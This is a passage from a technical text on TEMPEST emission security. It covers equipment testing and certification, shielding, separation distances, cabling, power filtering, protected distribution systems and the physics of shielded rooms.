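Suppose a German agency occupies a whole building and wants to process Secret information in a room 12 m from the fence. Without shielding, the room is in Zone 0 and the agency needs a Level A device. A shielded enclosure that reduces emissions by 20 dB raises the equivalent distance to 120 m. That puts the room in Zone 2, where a Zone 2 device is enough. The table shows the results for other amounts of shielding.

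| Shielding | Equivalent distance | Building zone | Device for Secret | Device for Confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 m | Zone 0 | Level A device | Zone 1 device |
| 5 dB | 21 m | Zone 1 | Zone 1 device | Zone 2 device |
| 20 dB | 120 m | Zone 2 | Zone 2 device | Zone 3 device |
| 40 dB | 1,200 m | Zone 3 | Zone 3 device | Zone 3 device |

These results depend on filtered lines. With an unfiltered power or data cable, the room with 20 dB of shielding would have an equivalent distance of 120 m for radio and almost no protection against someone who could reach the cable.

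The 20 dB enclosure also exceeds the Zone 2 threshold by only 1.6 dB. If the door seals wear and the shielding falls to 18 dB, the equivalent distance drops to 95 m, the room returns to Zone 1, and the Zone 2 device emits too much for Secret material. Moving the fence 2 m closer would have the same effect. An enclosure rated at 30 dB would give 379 m and leave much more margin for wear. ANSSI requires periodic measurements of shielded rooms and warns that doors, ventilation panels and the plates where cables enter need maintenance.

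Under the American grid, the unshielded room would count as Facility Zone A, and any equipment with stronger emissions than Level I allows would carry a hazard warning. If the room were shielded and measurements confirmed an equivalent distance of 120 m, it would count as Facility Zone C, and no equipment would carry a warning.

Which solution is cheaper depends mostly on how much equipment the room will hold. For a single workstation, a Level A model may cost less than an enclosure with its own door, filters and ventilation. With dozens of machines, the extra cost of each one adds up, and an enclosure also lets the agency choose from a wider range of equipment. NSTISSC accepts shielding a whole facility when a system is so large and complex that protecting the individual equipment would be impossible or exorbitantly expensive, but only after a thorough cost comparison.

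## Testing and certifying equipment

A laboratory test determines a device's equipment level. The fullest public description of such a test is in NSA's *NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92* (1999), the American standard of December 1992. NSA released it in 1999 in response to a freedom-of-information request, with about half the text blacked out. The standard covers complete devices, whether in development, in production or newly modified. NSA calls testing a power supply or a resistor by itself "meaningless".

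### Planning the test

Testers first write a plan, much of which lists the device's red signals, the circuits each one passes through, how fast it changes, and every red or black line that enters or leaves the device. The model plan that NSA (1999) attached to the standard gives printer data and the traffic between processor and memory as examples of red signals. Testers must also look for circuits that aren't supposed to carry red data but might pick it up. Clock signals are an obvious place to check because they run to many parts of a device, and their harmonics (multiples of their frequency) can carry data out of the case.

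The testers then choose test messages to run through the device. These must put the device through every combination of conditions it will meet in use and be easy to recognise in a received signal. The plan includes a prediction of what a leak would look like and a list of the operating modes the testers will try. Approval doesn't cover any mode or configuration that the plan leaves out without good reason.

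### In the chamber

The device normally sits in a shielded room, on a copper or brass sheet of at least one square metre. The receivers stay outside. The machine that supplies the test data also stays outside, because it handles much the same signals as the device and testers could mistake its emissions for a leak. Before the test, the testers switch on everything except the device and check that the background is no stronger than the limits, apart from some low-frequency noise on the power line. For Levels II and III, the standard layout adds two metres of unshielded extension to the power cord and uses signal cables at least two metres long, so that any leak has long wires to radiate from.

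Testers run the device in all its modes, with its doors and panels as they would be in normal use, and search for electric fields, magnetic fields, and signals on power lines and black lines. They move and turn the antenna to find where the emission is strongest, and repeat this at least once for every tenfold increase in frequency. If no position stands out, they try places where leaks are likely, such as cable entries, air vents and doors. They make the formal radiation measurement 1 m from the device.

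Testers use two kinds of receiver. A tunable receiver scans the spectrum one slice at a time, and a non-tunable one takes in a fixed, broad band at once. A sample schedule in the standard runs from 1 MHz to 10 GHz, in slices between 0.25 and 5 MHz wide, but it only illustrates how to fill in the form. Censors removed most of the actual rules on frequencies and bandwidths.

### Deciding whether an emission carries data

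Testers have an advantage over an eavesdropper because they know what data the device is processing. They display the red signal, taken from a point inside the device, on one line of an oscilloscope and the received signal on another. If the received signal changes in step with the red one, the emission is correlated.

A correlation may be too weak to see by eye. In *Soft Tempest* (1998), Kuhn and Anderson inferred from published patents that some laboratories average it over millions of samples. N samples of unrelated noise show a correlation of around 1/√N by chance, or 0.001 for a million samples. A leak 40 dB weaker than the noise gives a correlation of about 0.01, which stands out clearly because it is ten times the chance level.

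A correlated emission can still be harmless. Suppose eight wires carry one byte at the same moment and an antenna picks up only their combined pulse. Its size depends on how many of the bits are ones, which the standard calls bit density. If four are ones, the byte could be any of 70 values. The pulse therefore narrows down the data without identifying it, as with the teletypewriter relays that engineers had rebuilt to fire together. The method for judging such cases is in a separate handbook, which was still classified when NSA released the standard.

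| Emission | Below the limit | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated, from the test set-up | Acceptable | Testers must fix the set-up |
| Uncorrelated, from the device | Acceptable | Acceptable if correctly identified |
| Correlated but harmless | Acceptable | Acceptable if correctly identified |
| Compromising | Acceptable | The device fails |

The government makes the final decision on whether testers have correctly identified an emission above the limit. Testers normally don't have to determine whether a correlated emission below the limit is compromising. A device that passes may therefore still emit compromising signals, and NSA warns that these can travel farther than 1 m.

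Testers can also take a shortcut that suits automatic equipment, measuring the strongest emission of any kind at each frequency and ignoring correlation. If that emission is below the limit, any compromising signal must be too. A device that produces a lot of harmless noise will fail this test and need the full search.

Measurements can be off by 2 dB at frequencies below 1 GHz and by 4 dB at higher frequencies, so a device that measures 1 dB under the limit could be slightly over it. By the open-air rule, a 4 dB error changes the distance at which someone can read a signal by a factor of about 1.6.

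### The missing limits

The limits for Levels I, II and III take up three appendices totaling 30 pages, and censors blacked out every page. The table of contents lists eight charts for Level I, three for Level II and one for Level III. The legible titles for Level I cover electric radiation, magnetic radiation and conduction along black lines. According to the standard's introduction, Level I equipment provides acceptable security against both radiated and conducted signals, while Level II and III equipment does so only against radiated signals, and only in a suitably protected place. BSI describes Level A in similar terms.

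Censors also removed the test categories, which depend on how fast the red signals change. An outside laboratory can copy the room, the layout and the search, but it can't tell a manufacturer whether a device passes. Approved laboratories have to renew their approval every three years and check their instruments every six months.

### Bringing emissions down

*Mitigating Compromising Electromagnetic Emanations in TEMPEST-Compliant Equipment Design* (Talîmbă-Mengu, Stănculescu and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting at the source of the emissions, a lesson the Naval Research Laboratory had learned in 1956. A digital pulse with steep edges contains frequencies far above the clock rate. As a rule of thumb, its spectrum starts to fall off steeply above 1/(π × t), where t is the pulse's rise time, or about 320 MHz for 1 nanosecond and 64 MHz for 5 nanoseconds. Designers can slow the edges with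 small resistors and shrink the current loops so that they radiate less.

The next barrier is the case. A wave fades as it passes through metal, at a rate set by the skin depth δ, which is 8.5 micrometres for aluminium at 100 MHz. The loss in decibels is about 8.69 × t/δ, where t is now the thickness of the metal. Aluminium a tenth of a millimetre thick therefore absorbs about 100 dB, which is more than anyone is likely to need. Real cases block much less because they have seams, vents and holes for cables. Designers close the seams with conductive gaskets and cover the vents with metal honeycomb whose cells are too narrow for the waves to pass through.

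Low-frequency magnetic fields are harder to block than high-frequency ones. Skin depth is inversely proportional to the square root of frequency, so in copper it grows from 6.6 micrometres at 100 MHz to 0.66 mm at 10 kHz. A copper sheet 1 mm thick absorbs only 13 dB at 10 kHz. Special magnetic alloys and moving the source further from the wall both work better than thin foil.

Signals most often escape through cables, according to Talîmbă-Mengu and colleagues. A filter works best at the wall of the case, because if it sits deeper inside, the wire between the filter and the wall can pick up the signal again. TEMPEST designers use passive filters because active ones contain powered electronics that may themselves emit signals.

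A cable's shield must touch the connector all the way round. Manufacturers sometimes twist the end of the shield into a short wire, called a pigtail, and fasten that to the case. This works for direct current, but a 5 cm pigtail has an inductance of roughly 50 nanohenries. At 100 MHz, that gives an impedance of about 31 ohms, enough to push current back along the outside of the cable.

Optical fibre avoids the problem for data lines because glass doesn't conduct electricity, so it can't act as an antenna or carry stray currents out of the case. The electronics that turn electrical signals into light still emit, so they belong inside the shield, and the power cord still needs a filter.

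Engineers benefit from checking for leaks during development. A small probe held over a circuit board can locate the source of a leak, and a clamp around a cable can measure the stray current on it. Measuring before and after each change shows which changes helped. If engineers wait until the formal test, they may have to redesign the case to fix a badly placed filter.

### Cheaper protection through software

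In 1998, shielded PCs cost many times more than ordinary ones, and hardly anyone outside diplomacy and defence bought them. Kuhn and his Cambridge colleague Ross Anderson proposed that software could provide some of the protection for almost nothing.

Kuhn and Anderson noticed that their receiver picked up only rapid changes in brightness along each line of a cathode-ray screen, so they smoothed the letters by removing the top 30% of the horizontal frequencies. Users could barely see the difference, but the text vanished from the receiver, even with the antenna right beside the monitor. They estimated the benefit at 10 to 20 dB, roughly the difference between two neighbouring classes of German equipment. This would cut an eavesdropper's range to between a third and a tenth of what it was.

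They also suggested ways to protect keyboards and disk drives. A keyboard's controller checks the keys in an endless loop, so an eavesdropper can average its signal over many repetitions. Adding random pauses and checking the keys in a random order would disrupt the averaging. A disk drive of that time might keep rereading the last track it had used, so software could move the drive's head to a track that held nothing secret.

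However, their receiver was little more than a modified television, and a better one might have recovered some of the smoothed text. The later evidence is mixed. A protective typeface didn't stop Tanaka's group from reading text through a power lead. Smoothing is also less suited to digital cables, which carry each shade of grey as a separate pattern of bits, so a slight change in shade can change the signal abruptly. Kuhn's later method of randomising the less significant colour bits worked better on these cables.

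Software protection hasn't replaced hardware protection in official approvals. BSI's public rules for tested equipment don't mention low-emission fonts. Kuhn and Anderson considered the fonts useful mainly for computers of medium sensitivity, or for an army that suddenly has to send ordinary PCs into the field. They recommended shielding as well for diplomats.

### Who approves equipment

National schemes differ in who does the testing and in how they make sure that later units match the one that passed.

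| Scheme | Who tests | What gets approval | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (archived rules) | The manufacturer, to a plan approved by NSA | A product in one configuration | Inspections by NSA |
| Germany | BSI | A complete set of equipment | A short measurement of every unit |
| United Kingdom | An independent laboratory | A product | Production audits |
| European Union | An accredited company or the national authority | The company | Reviews of its test documents |

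NSA's archived *Certified TEMPEST Products List* page describes the American procedure. The manufacturer submitted its production process for assessment, then a proposal for the product and a test plan. Once NSA had approved these, the manufacturer tested a production unit and submitted the results, along with a list of the product's critical features and a record of its exact configuration. NSA's own staff took an active part in this procedure, whereas an earlier scheme had left the judgment almost entirely to certified professionals in private industry. NSA's *TEMPEST Level II*, a companion list, excluded prototypes.

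In Britain, only CESG, then the information-security arm of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, could originally certify products. It later allowed independent laboratories to do so, and the testing company TÜV SÜD joined the scheme in 2012. Manufacturers needed regular production audits to keep their certificates. According to Professional Security Magazine, TÜV SÜD tested and certified an encryption device made by Cassidian in 90% less time than expected. Both firms had an interest in praising the scheme, but the figure suggests that the official queue was long.

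CESG's successor, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), now runs the British scheme. The *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) from UKAS, the national accreditation service, covers a laboratory in Gloucester that tests computers, printers and other equipment to Levels A, B and C. The tests measure electric and magnetic radiation and conduction along power and black lines, as those in the American standard do. The schedule cites SDIP-27/2 rather than SDIP-27/3, which appears to be later.

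The EU scheme concentrates on companies. According to the 2019 guidelines from the Council of the European Union, lists of approved products had become a burden to maintain because the technology changed so fast. A national authority therefore assesses a company's laboratory, staff, quality control and paperwork. At first the authority may retest the company's equipment in its own laboratory. As its confidence grows, it can move to brief checks and then to reading the test documents, and may let the company certify some products itself. This gets new models to customers sooner, but the authority's judgment of the company then matters more than any single test. The Council issued another document under the same title in December 2025, so some details may have changed.

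Governments accept some of each other's results. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Canadian Industrial TEMPEST Program* lists products with Dutch and British certificates for SDIP-27 Level A, and others certified to the American standard.

Few official prices are available. BSI charges nothing when a federal authority commissions the work and otherwise uses a fee schedule. It considers an application only if a federal authority has shown that it needs the product. For Level A, the manufacturer must also supply a technical report and any special adapters or test software.

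### The German rules on configurations

BSI tests one unit from series production and approves the whole set. For a workstation, the set includes the computer, monitor, keyboard, mouse, cables, and any switch that lets one keyboard and mouse control several computers. Only devices that BSI lists as separate products, such as some printers and scanners, can be tested and approved alone.

Even after a model is approved, every unit must pass a short measurement before it handles classified information, and it must reach the customer in the same configuration. This makes sense because supposedly identical machines can differ, as Boak reported of cipher machines. The public rules don't specify what the measurement involves.

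What happens after a change depends on whether BSI has already tested the new arrangement.

| Change to an approved computer | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Exchanging a part for one in the approved inventory | New short measurement |
| Removing a network card or disc burner | Seal the opening properly, then a new short measurement |
| Adding a network card or second monitor | Approval lapses |
| Fitting a part outside the inventory | New product, which needs full approval |
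| Combining parts from different approved computers | New product, which needs full approval |

The fourth row applies even if the original part is no longer on sale or the replacement is better. The manufacturer has to rework the protection for the changed part, show that it works with all the others, give the product a new name and apply again. This is a heavy burden for manufacturers of AI computers, because operators often replace the processors.

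The ban on combining approved parts makes sense because emissions depend on how the parts work together. A monitor with low emissions on its own cable may leak when a different computer drives that cable with faster pulses. A new network card adds a cable and clock signals, either of which could carry red data out of the case. NSA similarly warned that equipment connected to a certified product may not meet the standard.

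### How approved equipment fails

Many faults are mechanical. A loose seal leaves a gap that can radiate like an antenna. A ferrite, a ring of magnetic material that suppresses high-frequency current on a cable, may be missing or may have slipped to a position where it does little. Inspectors can see these faults, and the German rules require them to reject any unit with loose seals or unfixed ferrites. Finding a dirty gasket usually takes a measurement, because the gasket may look closed while making poor electrical contact.

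The short measurement can't detect damage that happens later. BSI requires owners to guard tested equipment against tampering and, if necessary, to have it tested again before reuse, but its public rules set no regular interval for retesting. Talîmbă-Mengu and colleagues recommend inspecting and replacing gaskets, cables and shield connections on a fixed schedule. Users also cause failures. Kuhn and Anderson mention ambassadors who wouldn't keep the doors of shielded rooms closed on hot days.

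Swapped parts are mainly a problem of record-keeping. Workstations of the same model look alike, so someone who moves desks can easily take the wrong keyboard. German suppliers must therefore deliver each set so that the recipient can tell which pieces belong together, with a list of every component and cable. They must leave out untested cables and mark any enclosed part that isn't on the list "Not permitted". In the American scheme, NSA's inspectors could compare later production with the critical features list and the configuration record.

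According to the EU guidelines, buyers often lack the knowledge or equipment to test a vendor's claims and have to trust the seller. The guidelines recommend asking the national TEMPEST authority for a certificate or other confirmation. In Germany, an agency that wants a device outside the official list must check with BSI that the device is approved for national classified information, particularly if the supplier is foreign. Brand names can also mislead buyers. NSA listed products under the company that built the TEMPEST version, so an ordinary computer of the same make was not certified.

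A product's absence from a list doesn't necessarily mean it failed certification. The American list omitted products whose makers had never applied or were still waiting, as well as those that had failed or lost their certificates. NATO's *Application Form* page for vendors warns of a backlog of approved products not yet in its catalogue.

A device can also pass every test and still be open to an attack the tests don't cover. Kuhn and Anderson report that a reader of an early draft told them he had got data signals out of American TEMPEST-certified equipment by aiming a 10 GHz microwave beam at it. This is a single unconfirmed account, but it fits Yan and colleagues' experiments. The legible parts of the American standard describe how to measure what a device emits by itself, and they don't call for aiming a transmitter at it. Testers must report any leak they come across outside the standard's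 requirements, but they would find this one only by testing for it deliberately.

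## Installing equipment: separation distances, cables and power

A device can pass its laboratory test and still leak after installation, because it is now near wires, pipes and machines that weren't in the test chamber. Its emissions might fade below the noise within a few metres in open air, but a telephone line 10 cm from the case can pick them up while they are still strong and carry them out of the building.

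NSTISSC warns in its 1995 installation manual that a system can emit signals beyond its boundary even when every component meets the test standard. Emissions also depend on the length, position and shielding of the cables between components, and on how each unit is grounded.

### How a signal gets onto a wire

A signal can cross from one conductor to another without contact. A changing voltage on a red wire moves charge on a black wire beside it, and a changing current induces a voltage in the black wire through its magnetic field. For two parallel wires at a height h above a metal floor and a distance d apart, the magnetic coupling depends on the mutual inductance M, in microhenries per metre:

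M = 0.1 × ln(1 + 4h²/d²)

The induced voltage is:

V = 2π × f × M × L × I

Here f is the frequency in MHz, L is the length in metres over which the wires run side by side, I is the current in microamps, and V is in microvolts. The formula holds while L is much shorter than a wavelength. In a good cable the outgoing and returning currents nearly cancel, so I is the small remainder. Suppose that remainder is 10 microamps at 10 MHz, and the wires run together for 2 m at 10 cm above the floor.

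| Distance between wires | Induced voltage |
|---|---|
| 5 cm | 51 dBµV |
| 15 cm | 42 dBµV |
| 50 cm | 25 dBµV |
| 1 m | 14 dBµV |

Kuhn's proposed limit for signals on power lines is 45 dBµV. By a rough comparison, the wire at 5 cm exceeds this limit and the one at 15 cm does not. Moving from 50 cm to 1 m reduces the voltage by about 11 dB, whereas doubling the distance in open air reduces a radiated field by only 6 dB. A short separation between equipment and wire therefore gives a lot of protection, but once the signal is on the wire, distance may hardly help, as Tanaka's group found with its 30 m extension cable.

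### The nine recommendations

The American grid assigns a recommendation, lettered A to I, to each combination of equipment level and facility zone. Recommendation A, for Level I equipment in a Zone A facility, starts with a 50 cm separation between red equipment and anything that might carry its signals away. The table gives the minimum distances from red equipment for all nine recommendations.

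| Recommendation | Equipment and facility | Black equipment | Black wires that leave the inspectable space or connect to a transmitter | Black power lines | Fortuitous conductors that leave the inspectable space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Level I, Zone A | 50 cm | 50 cm | 50 cm | 50 cm |
| B | Level II, Zone A | 1 m | 1 m | 1 m | 1 m |
| C | Level III or other, Zone A | 1 m | 1 m | 1 m | 1 m |
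| D | Level I, Zone B | 50 cm | 50 cm | 50 cm | None |
| E | Level II, Zone B | 1 m | 1 m | 1 m | None |
| F | Level III or other, Zone B | None | 1 m | 1 m | 1 m |
| G | Level I, Zone C | None | 50 cm | 50 cm, if connected to a transmitter | None |
| H | Level II, Zone C | None | 1 m | 1 m, if connected to a transmitter | None |
| I | Level III or other, Zone C | None | 1 m | 1 m, if connected to a transmitter | None |

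The separation distance doubles from Level I to Level II and stays the same for Level III. A smaller inspectable space generally adds to the list of things that need separation but doesn't increase the distance.

Under every recommendation, red cables need only 5 cm of separation from the same kinds of black wires and power lines, or 15 cm if they run parallel for more than 30 m. The wider separation makes sense because coupling builds up along the run. By the formula above, a low-frequency signal couples about as much over an 83 m run at 15 cm separation as over a 30 m run at 5 cm.

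Two gaps in the table look odd. Recommendation F sets no separation from black equipment, although E requires a metre for equipment that emits less in the same zone. This may be a mistake, since F's heading also gives the wrong equipment level. D and E leave out fortuitous conductors such as pipes, which can carry a signal well beyond the 20 to 100 m of a Zone B facility. A cautious planner would still keep Level II equipment a metre from these conductors.

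If the installers can't keep the required distance, a CTTA must review whether to add filters or other countermeasures. In an existing building, the CTTA may ask for a test first.

### The 2014 revision and NATO's SDIP-29

The newer American guidance, CNSSAM TEMPEST/1-13, dates from 17 January 2014 despite its number. Its text isn't public, but a Defense Department checklist gives some idea of what changed. The table compares the checklist's 2013 and December 2025 editions on STIG Viewer. The later edition cites the new memorandum.

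| Separation | 2013 checklist | 2025 checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Red processor from black equipment | 50 cm | 1 m, if the black equipment has lines to a transmitter |
| Red processor from black wires connected to a transmitter | Not listed | 1 m |
| Red processor from black wires that leave the inspectable space | Not listed | 30 cm |
| Red cable from black cable | 5 cm | 5 cm, or 15 cm for parallel runs over 30 m |

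The 2025 rules focus more on transmitters and on wires that leave the site, and less on other black equipment. The current checklist on STIG Viewer requires no separation distance between red and black cables if metal conduit or an enclosed metal tray separates them. It also requires red cables to be kept away from digital switches inside the inspectable space, such as network routers. The 2013 version had neither provision. The 15 cm rule is new to the checklist, but American guidance from NSTISSC already included it in 1995.

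These are one department's minimum distances, and a CTTA can require more, so the memorandum may still contain a fuller set of distances. The memorandum remains in force in military construction. The US Army Corps of Engineers' specification for wiring the Pentagon's secret-level network, *Protected Distribution System (PDS) for SIPRNET Communication Systems* (2025), requires installers to follow it when separating red and black cables.

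SDIP-29 is the NATO equivalent and covers grounding as well as the distances between cables. It is classified Restricted, so outsiders can't check whether its distances match the American ones.

### Cables and optical fibre

A shield reduces the signal a red cable gives off and the signal a black cable picks up. NSTISSC recommends an overall braid of tinned copper that covers 85 to 90% of the cable's surface and makes contact all the way round at both ends. The shield shouldn't also serve as the signal's return path. Recommendations A, B and C, for the smallest inspectable spaces, call for shielding and insulation on all red wire cables.

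When a cable's shield is connected at both ends, a slight voltage difference between the ends drives current through the shield and the building's ground, and this loop can radiate. To prevent this, the installer can connect the shield at one end only or replace the cable with optical fibre.

Fibre carries light and doesn't radiate, so red and black fibres may share a tray, unlike red and black wires. They shouldn't share a cable, because a technician could easily connect the wrong fibre. Each black fibre in a red tray needs an opaque, non-conductive sheath.

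The fibre cable must also contain no metal. Many cables have a steel wire to take the strain when installers pull them through a duct. Unlike the glass, the steel can pick up a red signal, and it runs the full length of the cable. NSTISSC therefore treats a red fibre cable with a metal strength member or metal shielding as a metal line.

### Isolators and filters on signal lines

Isolation is a fallback for black lines that can't be placed far enough from red equipment. A filter blocks the frequencies a line doesn't need, but it leaves a metal path for the rest, so a red signal within the permitted band still gets through. It also diverts the blocked frequencies to ground, where the current may escape by another path.

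An optical isolator converts the signal into light and back again, which breaks the metal path. If the light passes through the shield in a narrow metal tube, the isolator can provide more than 120 dB of isolation, a millionfold reduction in voltage, at frequencies from direct current to 10 GHz. However, an analogue isolator passes everything in its working band, including any trace of a red signal already present. Some digital isolators regenerate and retime each pulse, which should remove the kind of irregularities NSA once looked for in enciphered radio transmissions.

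Installers can use fewer isolators by fitting them to the telephone trunk lines where these leave the building, rather than to each handset's line. The 1995 manual suggested using a video cassette recorder as a one-way filter on a metal television cable that served one or two sets.

### Power and grounding

Equipment can put a red signal onto its own power cord, and a power line can also pick one up from the air. Some large sites therefore have separate red and black power supplies. Red power feeds classified equipment that lacks TEMPEST approval, and it may not feed black equipment, lighting or ventilation. Level I equipment can use black power because its internal filters are adequate.

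NSTISSC recommends keeping Level II, Level III and untested equipment on separate circuits from radio transmitters and from black equipment whose signal lines leave the inspectable space. The two groups can share a circuit if either has power-line filters. If the average load is below 100 kilovolt-amperes (kVA), the power lines should also stay within the inspectable space, or a CTTA should consider filters. A site whose transformer is inside the inspectable space and supplies at least 100 kVA needs no filter on its mains supply.

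NSTISSC gives no reason for the 100 kVA threshold. One possible reason is that many machines on one transformer hide each other's signals, which was also the assumption behind the old ten-teletypewriter rule. Van Eck's results with terminals give some reason to doubt that assumption, although he tested radiation rather than power lines.

One set of filters for a whole building costs a lot and generally works less well than filters on individual machines. A filter's coils lose much of their effect when a large current saturates them, and a designer who knows a particular machine can match the filter to it. But the manual doesn't treat power filters as an assured way of suppressing emanations.

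Other power equipment may help. A transformer with three internal metal screens works well if it sits close to the equipment and the installer doesn't bridge it with a shared ground or neutral wire. A solid-state uninterruptible power supply converts the mains to direct current and back, so little of the signal should get through. A motor that drives a generator gives less certain isolation, especially if both share a shaft and housing.

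Grounding matters because a filter sends the unwanted signal into the ground system. If the route back to the source is long, the signal may spread through the building and radiate. NSTISSC recommends a broad metal plane or grid under the equipment, with bonding leads no longer than a twentieth of the wavelength at the highest frequency that matters. That is 15 cm at 100 MHz but 1.5 cm at 1 GHz, so a wire that grounds a machine well at one frequency can act as an antenna at another. The green safety wire in the power supply can't replace the plane because the installer doesn't control which signals travel along it, but every machine still needs that wire to protect people from shocks.

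### Radio transmitters near red equipment

If a red signal gets into a transmitter, the transmitter may broadcast it along with its own signal, perhaps for many kilometres. The 1995 manual uses the code name NONSTOP for the main danger to vehicles, aircraft and ships. The instruction on NONSTOP is secret, but the published countermeasures focus on transmitters and the wires connected to them, so NONSTOP probably involves this kind of leak.

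NSTISSC recommends at least 3 m between a transmitter and red equipment that doesn't meet Level I. The U.S. Air Force's *Emission Security Countermeasures Reviews* (2001), a manual that implemented the NSTISSC guidance, sets the distance according to the equipment's radiation zone.

| Equipment radiation zone | Distance from transmitter | Distance from its unshielded signal and control wires |
|---|---|---|
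| A, under 3 m | 2 m | 50 cm |
| B, 3 to 20 m | 3 m | 1 m |
| C, 20 to 100 m | 5 m | 2 m |
| D, over 100 m | 10 m | 3 m |

Shielding the control wires reduced their required separation to 15 cm, and fibre control lines needed none. The rules also required mobile phones to be kept 5 m from red equipment if they were needed for work, and 10 m if they were personal phones that could still receive calls. Short-term visitors could leave hand-held radios on because they kept moving around the building.

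### Protected distribution systems

Sometimes a red line has to leave the secure room and cross a corridor or yard where people without the right clearance may go. Encryption is preferred in these cases. The alternative is a protected distribution system, a conduit or other carrier that makes tampering easy to notice. CNSS Instruction 7003, *Protected Distribution Systems (PDS)* (2015), issued by the committee that succeeded NSTISSC, sets the rules for these systems. The rules are meant to detect break-ins rather than prevent them, and they forbid these systems in areas where nobody controls access.

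Category 1 carriers are for well-controlled surroundings and may be as simple as plastic pipe. Category 2 carriers, which come in five types, give more protection. A Secret line needs a Category 1 carrier in an area controlled for Confidential information, but a Category 2 carrier in an area with only limited access.

| Carrier | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Hardened | Steel or other iron-based conduit with sealed joints, in view and normally 2.5 cm clear of the wall |
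| Buried | 1 m deep, plus a concrete casing or equivalent container where the threat is medium |
| Suspended | At least 5 m up, on controlled property, with lighting at night |
| Alarmed | An alarm that detects penetration, with guards able to respond within 15 minutes |
| Continuously viewed | Somebody watches it at all times |

Guards or other trained staff must inspect a Secret line at random once a day in low-threat areas and twice a day in medium-threat areas, unless the line has an alarm or is under constant watch. STIG Viewer's *Protected Distribution System (PDS) Construction* (2026) recommends an alarmed carrier where the line runs above a false ceiling or under a raised floor, since inspectors can't see it there. The carrier needs markings at least every 3 m, but they must not identify it as a protected system.

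Much of this guidance is about wiretapping, but metal conduit also affects emanations. It shields the cable inside but can act as a fortuitous conductor and carry signals out of the room. A CTTA may therefore require grounding or non-conductive sleeves. USACE specifies non-conductive unions where the conduit passes through a secure room's wall, and 15 cm of separation between the conduit and water pipes, electrical wires or air conditioning.

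Contractors had until 30 September 2018 to bring existing systems into compliance, according to the *Industry Protected Distribution System (PDS) transition guidance* (2016) from the Defense Security Service, which supervised them at the time.

### A worked room

Suppose an American agency has a room with 30 m of inspectable space in every direction and wants to install a Level II server there. Recommendation E applies. The server sends its data through an encryption device to a black network switch, and an optical fibre carries the encrypted data from the switch out of the building. The separations for the encryption device come from the 2001 Air Force manual.

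| Item | Requirement | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Server to encryption device | 1 m | 1.2 m |
| Encryption device to black switch | 1 m | 1.2 m |
| Server to black switch | 1 m | 3 m |
| Server to black power cables | 1 m | 1.5 m |
| Server to the guards' radio transmitter | 3 m | 5 m |
| Server and switch on the same power circuit | Only with filters | Separate circuits |
| Server's power line, 10 kVA | Stays in the inspectable space, or CTTA review | Comes from the street, so the CTTA asks for a filter |
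| Black fibre in the red cable tray | No metal in the cable | Labelled "fibre" |

Suppose an installer runs out of the cable on the parts list and uses an outdoor type with a steel strength member. It lies against the red cables in the tray for 8 m and then leaves the building. All the measured distances are still correct and the network works normally, but the steel could carry signals from the red cables out to the street.

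An inspector who compares the room only with the drawing will miss a fibre cable with metal strength members, because the drawing shows only that the cable is fibre. To find the mistake, the inspector has to follow each cable from end to end and check the type printed on its jacket against the parts list. An ohmmeter can confirm the problem. With the cable disconnected, a low resistance between the strength members at its two ends shows that the metal is continuous.

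The inspector can then test whether the wire is carrying red data. The server processes a known pattern while a current probe, clamped around the cable where it leaves the room, feeds a receiver. If the received signal varies with the pattern, that would confirm the wire is carrying red data. Even if no such signal appears, the installer should replace the cable with a metal-free one, since a different server or a rearranged tray could change the result.

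## Specifying, building and testing a shielded room

If a site has too little space around its equipment, or too many machines to replace with low-emission models, the owner can put everything in a metal room. Choosing the metal is fairly easy, because even thin sheet steel blocks most radio signals very well. Letting in people, power, data and air without letting signals out is much harder.

### How metal stops a signal

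Shielding effectiveness (SE) is the number of decibels by which a shield weakens the field. For an unbroken sheet of metal, the Naval Facilities Engineering Command's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures* (1988), a US Navy handbook, splits it into three parts:

SE = R + A + C

R is the loss from reflection, and A is the loss from absorption. C corrects for waves that bounce back and forth inside the metal, and engineers usually ignore it when A is above about 10 dB.

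Reflection depends on wave impedance, the ratio of the electric field to the magnetic field. Far from its source, a radio wave in air has an impedance of 377 ohms. The impedance of metal is a tiny fraction of an ohm, and this mismatch makes most of the wave bounce off. The usual formula for such a wave, which engineers call a plane wave, is:

R = 108 + 10 × log₁₀(σ / (μ × f))

Here f is the frequency in MHz, σ is the metal's conductivity relative to copper, and μ is its magnetic permeability relative to air. For copper, R is 108 dB at 1 MHz and 68 dB at 10 GHz.

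The part of the wave that enters the metal drives currents, which turn its energy into heat. The skin depth δ, which sets the rate of absorption, is the depth at which the field has fallen to 37% of its strength at the surface, as the security engineer Bruce Gabrielson explains in *Assessing the Need for Shielding at Secure Data Processing Facilities*. In micrometres, it is:

δ = 66 / √(f × μ × σ)

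As in an equipment case, each skin depth of metal absorbs 8.69 dB.

Close to a transformer or a loop of wire, the field is mainly magnetic and its wave impedance is low, so the metal reflects little of it. Absorption must provide most of the shielding, which favours steel, whose permeability at low frequencies is over 200, compared with 1 for copper and aluminium. The table compares the absorption in 0.9 mm of each metal with the magnetic shielding that NSA requires. The figures for steel are based on an assumed permeability of 200 and a tenth of copper's conductivity.

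| Frequency | Copper | Steel | NSA requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kHz | 4 dB | 17 dB | 20 dB |
| 10 kHz | 12 dB | 53 dB | 55 dB |
| 100 kHz | 37 dB | 168 dB | 90 dB |

That is the thickness of two 26-gauge steel sheets. According to the Navy handbook, two such sheets, one on each side of a wooden board, could meet the requirement. The table is fairly consistent with this, since reflection and the gap between the sheets should supply the missing 2 or 3 dB.

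Brick and concrete conduct electricity poorly, so they reflect and absorb little of a radio signal. That is why BSI doesn't count masonry, glass or concrete as a significant obstacle to emissions. Gabrielson cites research in which a single layer of dry brick had a negligible effect below 300 MHz and usually weakened signals by less than 5 dB above that. The steel bars in reinforced concrete give some protection at about 3 MHz but virtually none above 30 MHz, where most data-processing equipment emits.

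### Why gaps matter more than the metal

By the formulas above, aluminium foil 0.01 mm thick should weaken a 10 GHz signal by about 168 dB. But Gabrielson's slides *TEMPEST Low Emission Controlled Design* (2002) give only 66 dB for a room lined with conductive foil. The difference comes from seams and openings, as it does in equipment cases.

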